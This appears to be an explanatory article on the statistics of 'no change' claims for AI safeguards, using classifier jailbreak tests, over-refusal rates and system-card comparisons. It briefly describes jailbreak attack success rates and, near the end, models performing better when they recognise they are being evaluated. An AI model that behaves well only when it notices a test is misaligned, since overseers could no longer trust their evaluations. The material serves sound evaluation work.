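# Testing whether a safety intervention left refusal or misuse rates unchanged

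## What it means to say that refusal or misuse rates did not change

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer requests in ordinary language. Their developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon. Many developers add other safeguards. One is a classifier, a separate model that scores text as harmful or harmless and can block a conversation. Another is a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Any such change is an intervention if a developer makes it for safety and wants to know its effect.

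A safety intervention can fail to stop people who want harmful help, and it can block people who don't. Developers therefore compare refusal and misuse rates with and without the intervention, and they often report that a rate did not change. A company that adds a classifier hopes that ordinary users will see no more refusals than before, but it would be alarmed if misuse stayed the same. In both cases, showing that a rate did not change is harder than showing that it did.

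### Refusal of harmless requests, refusal of harmful requests, and misuse

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a system declines or blocks, and it means little unless we know which requests were tested. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) ran their classifiers on two sets of harmless chemistry exam questions. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder graduate-level test.

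Whether a high refusal rate is good also depends on the set of requests. *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, uses "refusal rate" to mean the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses, so higher is better. The firm combines this with the rate of compliance on harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. Sharma and colleagues consider a rise in the refusal rate on everyday traffic undesirable because they are worried about over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

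Refusals of malicious and benign requests can rise together. Anthropic found that on cyber-related coding tests, its Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more. A single refusal rate would hide this difference, and it would also depend heavily on the mix of requests. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic sequences designed by AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refuses 76.4% of toxin sequences and 6.6% of benign ones. The overall refusal rate would be 41.5% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 7.3% if only one sequence in every hundred were a toxin, even though the model behaves identically in both cases.

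Pooling harmful and harmless requests can produce a false finding of no change. For example, given 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, a system might refuse 90 harmful requests and 9 harmless ones before an intervention, then 72 harmful and 27 harmless ones afterwards. The total is 99 both times, but over-refusal has tripled and the number of harmful requests not refused has risen from 10 to 28.

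Anthropic's system cards, which contain each model's safety test results, report rule-breaking and benign requests separately. In the *Claude 4 1 System Card*, the share of harmless responses to rule-breaking requests is 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for Opus 4, while refusals of benign requests have their own table. "Harmless response" is a wider category than refusal, since a model can answer a dubious request without giving dangerous help. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, from August 2025, describes training models to do this. Its opening example is a request for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, from a user who may be planning a holiday show or building explosives. When intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to be as helpful as safety limits allow, which can mean an answer between full help and a flat refusal.

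The misuse rate is the share of attempts or conversations in which the system gives harmful help, so it can't be calculated by subtracting the refusal rate from 100%. Measuring it requires a definition of harmful help. Sharma and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the output was not a refusal and a grading model judged that it answered the harmful question. The output also had to cover at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer, and at least two harmful topics. A vague reply therefore counts as a failed attack even if the system did not refuse.

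A misuse rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per conversation. Every prompt in a laboratory test may be an attack, but most conversations on a public service are innocent, so the same system will show a far lower misuse rate per conversation there. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Anthropic that asks Claude, after each response, for a short safety assessment of the conversation. The assessment includes separate items for whether the request was potentially harmful and whether Claude refused. An analyst needs both because a harmful request that Claude refused counts as attempted misuse but not as misuse.

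### The 2025 classifier report

The classifier paper is a good worked example because it also contains a claim of no change. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and used a language model to generate examples of each. They then trained two classifiers on these examples, one to check what the user types and one to check the model's answer as it appears. The second can stop the answer partway through.

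Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak. But that version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate the team called impractically high.

The team then built an improved version that targeted only chemical weapons and used it to guard the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% of attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%. To see what ordinary users would notice, the team randomly sampled 5,000 conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai. The refusal rate in this sample rose by 0.38 percentage points.

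The difference between two rates is measured in percentage points (pp), so a rise from 1.2% to 1.6% is 0.4 pp. The company wrote "0.38%", but it is clear from the paper that this means 0.38 pp, not 0.38% of the earlier rate. That is 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's public announcement of the paper, called this increase slight and "not statistically significant". It also called the measure an over-refusal rate on harmless queries, which is not quite right because a random sample of live traffic may include a few requests that the classifiers ought to block. Most of the 19 are probably false alarms, since few people ask a chatbot about chemical weapons, but a count of refusals cannot separate false alarms from correct blocks.

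Any further calculation needs both refusal rates, but Sharma and colleagues plot these in a chart and give only the difference between them in their text. The rate of 1.74% elsewhere in the paper is for classifiers with a different constitution. The following table therefore uses assumed counts, and only the sample size and the difference come from Anthropic.

| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
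|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Refusals (assumed) | 60 | 79 |
| Refusal rate | 1.20% | 1.58% |

### What "no effect" can mean

The true effect, δ (delta), is the refusal rate with the intervention minus the rate without it, across all the conversations the service might receive. The sample gives only an estimate of δ. A claim that an intervention had "no effect" on refusals may mean any of three things.

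Read literally, the claim that a rate did not change means that δ is exactly zero, which statisticians call a point null hypothesis. This is true of some changes. For example, changing how a company stores its logs cannot move the refusal rate if it doesn't affect any answers. A classifier built to block content is much less likely to leave the rate exactly the same.

The writer may instead mean that δ is too small to matter. Under this small-effect hypothesis, δ lies between −m and +m, where the margin m is the largest change that would still count as no change for the decision at hand. Somebody has to choose m, and people differ on what counts as small. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi treated it as important that the model refused 0.23% of benign test requests when Sonnet 4.5 had refused 0.05%, a gap of 0.18 pp. Anthropic called a rise twice that size slight, though that rise was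 on live traffic and not on a set of test prompts.

The remaining possibility is that a test did not detect an effect. This describes one test on one sample, and readers can infer very little about δ from it until they know how sensitive the test was. A comparison of fifty conversations with fifty others would miss almost any realistic change in a refusal rate near 1%.

Anthropic's announcement mixes these claims in one sentence. The company wrote that the classifiers "did not substantially increase" over-refusal, which means that any increase was small, but supported this by saying that the increase was not statistically significant, which means only that the test did not detect one. A hurried reader could conclude that over-refusal did not increase at all. Other wordings are ambiguous. For example, Anthropic described the behaviour of its Opus 5 model in multi-turn conversations as "in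 line with Opus 4.8", which could mean no difference, a small difference, or no detected difference.

Whether a test detects a change depends partly on sample size, so the result alone doesn't show whether the change matters in practice. A test can miss a rise in refusals that would drive users away if the sample is small, and can detect a rise that nobody would mind if the sample is very large.

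### The statistics of two proportions

Call the refusal rate without the classifiers p₀ and the rate with them p₁. The observed difference is

d = p₁ − p₀ = 0.0158 − 0.0120 = 0.0038, or 0.38 pp.

If Anthropic drew fresh conversations and repeated the comparison, d would come out differently by luck alone. The standard error (SE) measures the typical size of that luck. Each conversation ends in a refusal or it does not, rather like the toss of a heavily biased coin, and the rate in a sample of n such tosses has variance p(1 − p)/n. For two independent samples the variances add, so

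SE = √[ p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ ].

With the assumed counts, the standard error is √[(0.012 × 0.988 + 0.0158 × 0.9842)/5,000] ≈ 0.00234, or 0.234 percentage points. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it requires four times as many conversations.

A **confidence interval** uses the standard error to give a range of plausible values for δ. The usual 95% interval is d ± 1.96 × SE, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Here the interval runs from about −0.08 to +0.84 pp. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true δ. This does not mean that δ has a 95% probability of lying in this particular interval. Calculating that probability would require a prior, which is a probability distribution for δ before the data come in. The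 interval includes zero, but it also includes an increase of 0.8 pp, which would mean two thirds more refusals than before.

The **p-value** is the probability of getting a difference at least as far from zero as the one observed if δ were exactly zero. Dividing d by its standard error gives 0.38/0.234 ≈ 1.62, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10 under the normal distribution. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which happens exactly when the 95% interval, calculated with the same standard error, excludes zero. Because the calculation assumes that there is no effect, the p-value is not the probability that there is no effect, although it is easy to misread it that way.

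These results depend on the assumed baseline of 1.2%. If the true baseline was 2%, or 100 refusals, a rise of 19 would have a standard error of 0.29 pp and an interval from −0.19 to +0.95 pp. If it was 0.5%, or 25 refusals, the interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.70 pp and exclude zero. Anthropic's statement that the rise was not significant narrows the range of plausible baselines a little. If the company treated the two rates as coming from separate samples, the rise would have been significant at any baseline below roughly 0.76%. The assumed 1.2% is consistent with the statement, but so are many higher values.

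**Power** is the probability that a test will give a significant result when a real effect of a stated size exists. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level it is approximately

power ≈ Φ(|δ|/SE − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. If the classifiers truly raise refusals by 0.38 pp from a baseline of 1.2%, a comparison of this size has a power of about 37%. It would miss the effect in nearly two studies out of three. To have an 80% chance of detection, which is a common target, the true rise would need to be about 0.7 pp.

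The **likelihood** takes the data as fixed and varies the hypothesis. For each possible value of δ, it is the probability of the observed data if that value were true. In the normal approximation it has the shape of a bell centred on the observed difference:

L(δ) ∝ exp[ −(d − δ)² / (2 × SE²) ].

Likelihoods are meaningful only as ratios. The data are about 3.7 times as probable if δ is 0.38 pp as they are if δ is zero, which weakly favours a rise. Because the likelihood curve is symmetric around 0.38 pp, the data are as probable under a true rise of 0.76 pp as under no rise.

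So far the two columns of counts have stood for separate samples of conversations. In a **paired design** the experimenter runs the same prompts with and without the intervention. Prompts that give the same outcome both times then say nothing about the direction of the effect. The information lies in the prompts whose outcome changes. Let b be the number that the system refuses only with the intervention and c the number that it refuses only without it. For n prompts,

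d = (b − c)/n and SE = √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n.

Sharma and colleagues report a paired comparison on 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude alone refused 3.6% of the queries. The classifiers, run on the same queries and answers, blocked a further 3.4%, so b is about 34. Because the classifiers can add a block but cannot undo a refusal, c is zero, and the standard error is 0.57 pp. An analyst who ignored the pairing and compared 36 refusals with 70 as if they came from different queries would get 1.00 pp. Pairing removes the variation that comes from drawing different prompts for each sample. The production comparison may well have been paired too, since the team describes a single set of 5,000 conversations. If so, 0.234 pp overstates the uncertainty.

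If the two sets of 5,000 conversations are treated as separate samples, counts of 60 and 79 refusals are compatible with a classifier that has no effect, one that adds too few refusals to notice, or one that increases refusals by two-thirds. Anthropic would have needed more evidence to conclude that refusals did not change.

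## Testing for a difference and finding none

Anthropic called the 0.38 pp rise in refusals "not statistically significant", which is the most common kind of evidence for a claim of no change. In this kind of test, an analyst assumes that the intervention had no effect and rejects that assumption only if the p-value is below 0.05. With the assumed counts of 60 and 79 refusals, the rise is about 1.62 standard errors and p is about 0.10, so the analyst keeps the assumption. With 84 refusals instead of 79, p would have been below 0.05 and the analyst would have rejected the assumption.

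### What the test does well

The test requires no margin or prior, so people who disagree about how many extra refusals users will tolerate, or how often classifiers misfire, will still get the same p-value from the same counts. A developer also can't get a more favorable result by choosing a generous definition of "small".

The test also limits false alarms. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who worked out the theory in 1933, treated a test as a rule for making decisions and asked how often the rule would be wrong in the long run. With a threshold of 0.05, about five in every hundred changes that have no effect will produce a significant result. A team that updates its safeguards every week needs some such limit, or it will keep investigating differences that are due to chance.

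Neyman and Pearson cared just as much about the opposite error, missing an effect that exists. A non-significant result is informative when the test would probably have detected an effect. If the classifiers had raised refusals by one percentage point from a baseline of 1.2%, a comparison of this size would have had a 97% chance of detecting the rise. It found no significant difference, which is good evidence against a rise that large.

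Ronald Fisher, who popularised significance testing, held in *The Design of Experiments* (1935) that an experiment may disprove a null hypothesis but can never prove it. On his view, a p-value of 0.10 leaves open whether the null hypothesis is true.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has given the most careful account of what a negative result can support. In her view, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have gone worse for the claim if it were false. Take the claim that the true rise is smaller than some value δ₁. Its severity is the probability of observing a larger difference than d if the true rise were δ₁:

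severity = Φ[(δ₁ − d)/SE].

For the classifier data, the claim that refusals rose by less than 1 percentage point has a severity of 0.996. The severity drops to 0.70 for a rise of less than 0.5 points and to 0.22 for less than 0.2 points. A defender of significance testing can therefore say that Anthropic's classifiers did not add a full percentage point of refusals. But this method can't establish that they had no effect, because the severity falls as the claimed limit approaches zero.

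### Absence of evidence

The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland made the standard objection in a 1995 note in the *British Medical Journal* titled *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. They discussed a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins in the gullet. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points.

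The less data a developer collects, the more likely they are to find no significant effect, even when the intervention has one. The table below assumes that an intervention raises the refusal rate from 1.20% to 1.58%. It also gives the smallest rise from 1.20% that each study would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| Conversations in each group | Chance of a non-significant result | Smallest rise detectable with 80% power |
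|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89% | 1.8 pp |
| 5,000 | 63% | 0.69 pp |
| 20,000 | 10% | 0.32 pp |
| 50,000 | under 1% | 0.20 pp |

A company that wants to announce that its safeguard left refusals unchanged has an incentive to stop after testing, say, 1,000 conversations, because a small or noisy study will probably fail to detect a change. This is a bad incentive even if nobody acts on it deliberately, since testing costs money and a team that already has the answer it hoped for has little reason to pay for more. A company that hopes to show a change has a better incentive, which is to run a larger and more precise study.

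### Reporting the smallest detectable effect

Defenders of the practice reply that a developer should publish the last column of that table along with the result. The smallest detectable effect at 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 for the test to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that 80% of repeated studies would reach it. "No significant difference, and we could have detected a rise of 0.7 pp" is much more useful than "no significant difference", and it adds only one line to the report. Publishing this figure would also have shown that the trial Altman and Bland criticised was too small to detect the effect it was looking for.

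This is a real improvement, but it doesn't justify the inference. A reader will naturally conclude that the rise was less than 0.7 pp. However, the 95% interval for the classifier example extends to 0.84 pp, so the data don't rule out rises that the study was supposedly large enough to detect. Power describes the study before anyone has seen the data, so it doesn't take the observed difference into account. If both groups had contained 60 refusals, the planned power would have been the same, but the evidence against a large rise would have been much stronger. Mayo's severity does use the observed difference. The claim that refusals rose by less than 0.38 pp would have a severity of 0.96 with 60 refusals in each group, but it has a severity of 0.50 with 60 and 79.

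Some analysts try to fix this by calculating power for the difference they observed. But John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey showed in *The Abuse of Power* (2001) that this "observed power" is only the p-value in another form. A p-value of 0.10 always corresponds to a power of about 37%, whatever the study was about. A power calculation is informative only if the effect size comes from a source other than the observed result, such as a judgement about how many extra refusals would drive users away.

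But a developer who decides whether 0.7 pp is small enough is choosing a margin, and the test then loses one of its main attractions, which was seeming to avoid that choice. An equivalence test would be more direct, because it checks whether the data rule out every effect beyond the margin. The smallest detectable effect can't establish that a change was small, but it is worth reporting, mostly because it shows when a study was too small to be informative.

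### The same 19 refusals as paired data

The analysis so far treats the two sets of 5,000 conversations as separate samples. If Sharma and colleagues instead ran the classifiers on the responses Claude had given, every change would be an added refusal, and the assumed counts would break down as follows.

| | Refused with classifiers | Answered with classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Refused without classifiers | 60 | 0 |
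| Answered without classifiers | 19 | 4,921 |

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the conversations whose outcome changed. If the intervention has no effect on the overall rate, a changed outcome is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Here all 19 went the same way. The exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × (1/2)¹⁹ ≈ 0.000004,

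where the factor of 2 allows for 19 changes in the opposite direction. The same 19 extra refusals that gave a p-value of 0.10 are now overwhelming evidence of an effect. The 60 refusals that Claude would have made anyway don't enter the calculation, so this result doesn't depend on the assumed baseline either.

The p-value matters little here, because if a classifier can only add refusals, a single blocked conversation shows that its effect is not exactly zero. The number of refusals it adds is more important. For 19 in 5,000, the exact 95% interval is 0.23% to 0.59%, which contradicts the claim that the classifiers had no effect but supports the claim that the effect was small. The paired analysis also excludes a rise of 0.84 percentage points, which remained possible when the counts were analysed as separate samples.

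Sharma and colleagues do not give the paired counts, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell which analysis is right. Perhaps Claude answered each conversation afresh for the second measurement. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some refusals would then disappear while new ones appeared, and there might be 30 new refusals and 11 lost ones instead of 19 and 0. But for the exact p-value to rise above 0.05 with a net increase of 19, roughly 33 of the original 60 refusals would have to disappear on the second run. It seems at least as likely that Anthropic used a test for separate samples on paired data. A developer that reports a non-significant difference should say whether it ran the same prompts twice and, if so, how many outcomes changed in each direction.

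### How developers compare a new model with the last one

Developers make most of their claims of no change in system cards, where they compare a new model with its predecessor. The two models differ in many ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of one intervention, but they raise the same statistical problem as a test of a single intervention. Developers rarely mention statistical significance when they make these claims.

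Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model performs "comparably" to Claude Opus 4.8 in tests of harmful requests, user wellbeing and child safety. The following figures come from tests through the developer API with no system prompt. The last column assumes that each ± is half the width of a 95% interval and that the two results are independent.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Difference (95% interval) |
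|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests | 97.46% ± 0.13 | 96.34% ± 0.16 | −1.12 pp (−1.33 to −0.91) |
| Refusals of single benign requests | 0.35% ± 0.04 | 0.09% ± 0.02 | −0.26 pp (−0.30 to −0.22) |
| Appropriate conduct in child-safety conversations | 89% ± 3 | 86% ± 4 | −3 pp (−8 to +2) |
| Appropriate conduct in suicide and self-harm conversations | 61% ± 10 | 69% ± 9 | +8 pp (−5 to +21) |

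The first two differences are far from zero. Opus 5 gave harmful help in 3.66% of cases, compared with 2.54% for Opus 4.8, a relative increase of 44%. It also refused benign requests about a quarter as often as Opus 4.8. The summary does not reveal the decline in harmless responses, but further into the card Anthropic acknowledges that the harmless response rate was "slightly below" that of recent models and attributes the gap mainly to illegal drugs and disordered eating.

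The two conversation tests detected no difference, but the self-harm test could reliably detect only a large one. If the ± figures have their usual meaning, the true change would have to be about 19 percentage points for this test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. So Anthropic uses "comparable" both for a change it clearly measured and for one it had little chance of detecting, and readers can't tell from the word why the company isn't worried.

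The tables don't include sample sizes, which would help. The ± on the harmless response rate suggests about 53,000 independent responses for Opus 5. The number of separate prompts is probably different, because the test covers seven languages and combines runs with and without extended reasoning, and related prompts provide less information than unrelated ones. If both models answered the same prompts, a paired analysis would probably narrow the intervals.

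Anthropic's older *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 also uses the word "comparable", for over-refusal rates of 0.08% ± 0.09 for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% ± 0.07 for Opus 4. The difference is 0.03 pp, with an interval from about −0.08 to +0.14 pp. If these are simple proportions, each model received around 4,000 benign requests and refused only two or three. This reconstruction is rough, because Anthropic also reports a rate of 0.01% for Opus 4 with extended reasoning, which is too low for a simple nonzero count from a few thousand responses. "Comparable" is a fair description because even a rise of 0.14 pp would be too small to matter in a test of sensitive but harmless questions. The test's failure to find a difference would not be enough to justify it.

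Anthropic is also more willing to acknowledge a change when it is favorable. Opus 4.1's harmless response rate was 1.49 percentage points higher than its predecessor's, and the company called this an improvement. Opus 5's rate fell by 1.12 percentage points, and the summary described this as comparable performance.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's performance on the standard safeguards tests as "broadly comparable" to Opus 5. Its harmless response rate was slightly lower, mainly on requests about illegal substances, and Opus 5 had already scored below Opus 4.8 on this measure. A series of models can get steadily worse even if each one is comparable to the one before, and the only way to notice is to compare the newest model with a fixed reference point. This is difficult because Anthropic updates its tests between releases and the scores in different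 cards don't match exactly.

The Opus 5.5 summary also reports that election-integrity results were slightly lower but "within the margin of error", a phrase whose meaning is unclear here. Many readers check whether two error bars overlap, which is not the same as testing the difference. In the Opus 5 card, Claude Fable 5 has a harmless response rate of 96.94% ± 0.21 and Claude Sonnet 5 has 96.65% ± 0.15. The bars overlap, yet the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.03 to 0.55 pp and excludes zero. An analyst who judges by overlap will report "no difference" too often.

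OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra performed "on par with or better than" its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all safety evaluations. But in one evaluation, which used harmful requests combining text and images, Astra did worse on hateful content. OpenAI says this regression "is not statistically significant" but gives no p-value or sample size alongside that claim. "On par" apparently includes results that were worse by an amount the test couldn't distinguish from chance. That may be harmless, but a reader can't tell without knowing how large a regression the test would have detected.

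Developers sometimes give a figure for an improvement but none to support the claim that nothing else changed. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says the safeguards are just as robust. The article has no figures for robustness. Blocks can fall because the classifiers make fewer mistakes or because they let more harmful requests through. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a test against determined attackers that is large enough to detect a meaningful loss of robustness.

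### Tests that every model passes

A larger sample doesn't help if the test is too easy. Researchers call a test saturated when every model scores close to the maximum. Such a test will show no difference almost regardless of how the model changed. Opus 5, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 all gave harmless responses to 100% of single harmful requests about child safety, and Anthropic says that Opus 5 saturated these benchmarks.

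Suppose that an intervention triples a model's failure rate on every kind of harmful request, from 10% to 30% on difficult requests and from 0.01% to 0.03% on easy ones. A test with 1,000 easy requests would produce an average of 0.1 failures before the intervention and 0.3 after it, and about two times in three the model would have no failures in either run. An analyst would need about 78,000 easy requests in each run, but only about 60 difficult ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

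The usual error bars don't show this. When a model passes every item, p(1 − p) is zero, so the standard error formula gives zero, as if the result were certain. Anthropic reports Opus 5's 100% without a ±.

A saturated score can hide failures that harder tests in the same card reveal. On single requests related to suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 both scored 99.28%. In longer conversations, where a simulated user gradually steers the model, Opus 5 scored 69% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. The conversation test is too small to show which model is better, but it does show that both often fail in a way that the single-request test rarely detects. On child safety, both models scored 100% on single requests and less than 90% in conversations.

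The thezvi post *Claude Opus 4.6* argues that if a model aces every test of some property, either we should presume it has the property or we needed better tests. A claim of no change usually needs better tests. A saturated test may show that both models are good enough on easy requests, but it can't show that they are equally good on hard ones.

OpenAI has replaced some of its saturated tests. It built its Production Benchmarks around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it dropped two older tests of prompt injection, the hiding of malicious instructions in material that a model reads. These harder tests leave room for scores to change, but they are biased against older models. If two models each fail on 5% of requests, though not always the same ones, a test built from the old model's failures will make the new model look better even though the two are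 equally safe overall. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its jailbreak test, where it expected earlier models to score low because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat them. A new model that only matches the old one on such a test has probably got worse.

Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) that the company's two new models "performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra" on most alignment evaluations. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time and reads similar scores as a sign of losing ground. The scores alone can't settle whether that is right, because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test could match its predecessor's scores and still be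 more dangerous in use.

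## Testing whether the difference lies within a stated margin

Advocates of equivalence testing think that a developer who claims that refusals did not change should have to prove it. A test of difference assumes no change, so the developer can keep making the claim unless there is enough evidence against it. An equivalence test instead assumes that the intervention changed the refusal rate by at least some margin m, and the developer can claim "no relevant change" only if the data rule this out. Running a small or noisy study no longer helps the developer, because such a study can rule out only large changes.

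This test requires someone to choose the margin, m. For the classifier example, 0.5 pp and 1 pp are both worth trying. From the assumed baseline of 1.2%, a rise of 0.5 pp would mean about 40% more refusals, and a rise of 1 pp about 80% more. The smaller margin has some precedent at Anthropic, where Sharma and colleagues allowed false alarms to rise by at most 0.5 pp on multi-turn WildChat conversations when they set their classifiers' thresholds.

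### From generic drugs to language models

The method comes from drug regulation. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that its version delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the bloodstream as the original. For years, companies tested for a difference and, if they found none, estimated the study's power. They declared the drugs equivalent if the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin. This resembles publishing the smallest detectable effect alongside a non-significant result.

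Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, showed in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987) that this "power approach" can give absurd results. He considered a small study comparing two drugs, with a margin of 20 units and an observed difference of 10. Under the power approach, the drugs count as equivalent if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2, even though the second result is much more precise. Schuirmann's two one-sided tests procedure gives the opposite answer in both cases.

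He also calculated how often the power approach would declare two drugs equivalent when their true difference was exactly at the margin. This error rate could reach 6% with about 12 volunteers and nearly 10% with about 40, and its maximum approached 20% in still larger studies. Many users believed it was 5%, because they ran the difference test at that level.

According to Shen, Russek-Cohen and Slud (2014), in *Exact calculation of power and sample size in bioequivalence studies*, Schuirmann's procedure is now the most common test for generic drugs, and the studies usually have fewer than 60 subjects. Such small studies can work because each volunteer takes both drugs (a paired design) and because drug concentration in the blood is a continuous measurement. A refusal is a rare yes-or-no event, so a developer needs a far larger sample of conversations.

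Psychologists took up the method much later. According to the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, they needed it during the replication crisis. Researchers were repeating well-known experiments, including some that seemed to show people predicting the future, and wanted to publish informative null results. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and in almost every case the evidence was a non-significant result. He released a spreadsheet and a software package to make equivalence tests easy to run.

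One of Lakens's examples is a replication of a study that had reported harsher moral judgements from people who had just seen organic food. The replication had 184 participants and found average judgements of 5.22 and 5.25 on a seven-point scale. With a margin of 0.384 points, the larger of the two p-values was 0.004, so the replication could rule out an effect that large. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, a 2018 tutorial by Lakens and two colleagues, covers ways to choose the smallest effect that matters.

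Language-model researchers have used equivalence tests since at least 2021, when *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* used them to check whether automatic measures of summary quality worked equally well on translated text. The tests are still rare in some areas where they would be useful. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory, performs as well as the original. None of the 16 sources stated a margin in advance. The sample is small and doesn't concern safeguards, but "negligible degradation" from compression is the same kind of claim as "comparable" in a system card.

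### The two one-sided tests

Schuirmann's procedure, usually abbreviated to TOST, splits the assumption of a relevant change into two hypotheses. One is that the intervention lowered the rate by at least m (δ ≤ −m) and the other is that it raised the rate by at least m (δ ≥ m). The analyst then calculates how far the observed difference d lies inside each limit, in standard errors:

z_lower = (d + m)/SE and z_upper = (m − d)/SE.

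Each z gives a one-sided p-value, 1 − Φ(z), which is the probability of observing a difference at least that far inside the limit if the true change were exactly at the limit. The analyst claims equivalence only if both p-values are below 0.05, which requires both z values to exceed 1.645. Researchers usually report only the larger p-value, because if it is below 0.05, the smaller one is too.

For the classifier data, d is 0.38 pp and the standard error is 0.234 pp.

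| Margin | p-value against a fall of m or more | p-value against a rise of m or more | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 pp | 0.0001 | 0.30 | Not shown |
| 1 pp | below 0.0001 | 0.004 | Yes |

The data easily rule out a large fall in refusals, so the result depends on the test against a rise. Anthropic could have claimed that the classifiers caused no relevant change if the margin was 1 pp, but not if it was 0.5 pp. Failing the test at 0.5 pp doesn't show that refusals rose by more than that, and the observed rise was smaller. As Schuirmann put it for drugs, a failed test means only that equivalence has not been shown, and a further study might still show it.

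A confidence interval gives the same verdict. The upper test passes when (m − d)/SE is greater than 1.645, which is the same as saying that d + 1.645 × SE is less than m. The lower test passes when d − 1.645 × SE is greater than −m. So both tests pass exactly when the whole interval

d ± 1.645 × SE

lies between −m and m. This is a 90% interval, because each end cuts off 5% of the normal distribution. Here it runs from about 0.0 to 0.77 pp, which fits inside a margin of 1 pp but not inside 0.5 pp.

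An equivalence test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval, and running two tests doesn't increase the risk of a false claim of equivalence. The true change can't be both a fall of at least m and a rise of at least m, so at most one of these hypotheses is true. A false claim of equivalence requires rejecting the true one, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other test to reject as well can't make a false claim more likely.

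### Ruling out only a change for the worse

A non-inferiority test uses only one of the two tests. It can show that the rate did not get worse by more than m, but not that any improvement was within a given limit.

This is the right test for over-refusal. A developer only needs to rule out a rise in refusals of harmless requests, because a fall would not be a problem. For the classifier data, the p-values are still 0.30 and 0.004, because the test against a rise already determined them.

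If a developer claims that a safeguard left the misuse rate unchanged, an equivalence test is usually appropriate, because a change in either direction would affect the decision. A substantial fall would be a reason to keep the safeguard, and a substantial rise would mean that it had backfired. But some interventions have other aims, such as reducing false alarms or computing costs, and then only a rise in misuse is a problem. Anthropic made this kind of claim, a non-inferiority claim, when it said that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2 were just as robust as before.

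A non-inferiority test and an equivalence test can give different results on the same data. In Anthropic's self-harm conversations, Claude Opus 5 scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.8, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +19 percentage points if the published error margins have their usual meaning. With a margin of 5 points, Opus 5 passes the non-inferiority test because the interval excludes a decline of 5 points. It fails the equivalence test because the interval extends well above +5, so Opus 5 may be much better than Opus 4.8. A report could accurately describe Opus 5 as "not much worse" than Opus 4.8, but not as "comparable".

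### How many conversations a developer needs

A developer can calculate the chance of passing an equivalence test before running the study. The table below gives this chance for a margin of 0.5 pp, a baseline of 1.2% and separate samples.

| Conversations in each group | No true change | True rise of 0.2 pp | True rise of 0.5 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 49% | 30% | 4% |
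| 10,000 | 89% | 59% | 5% |
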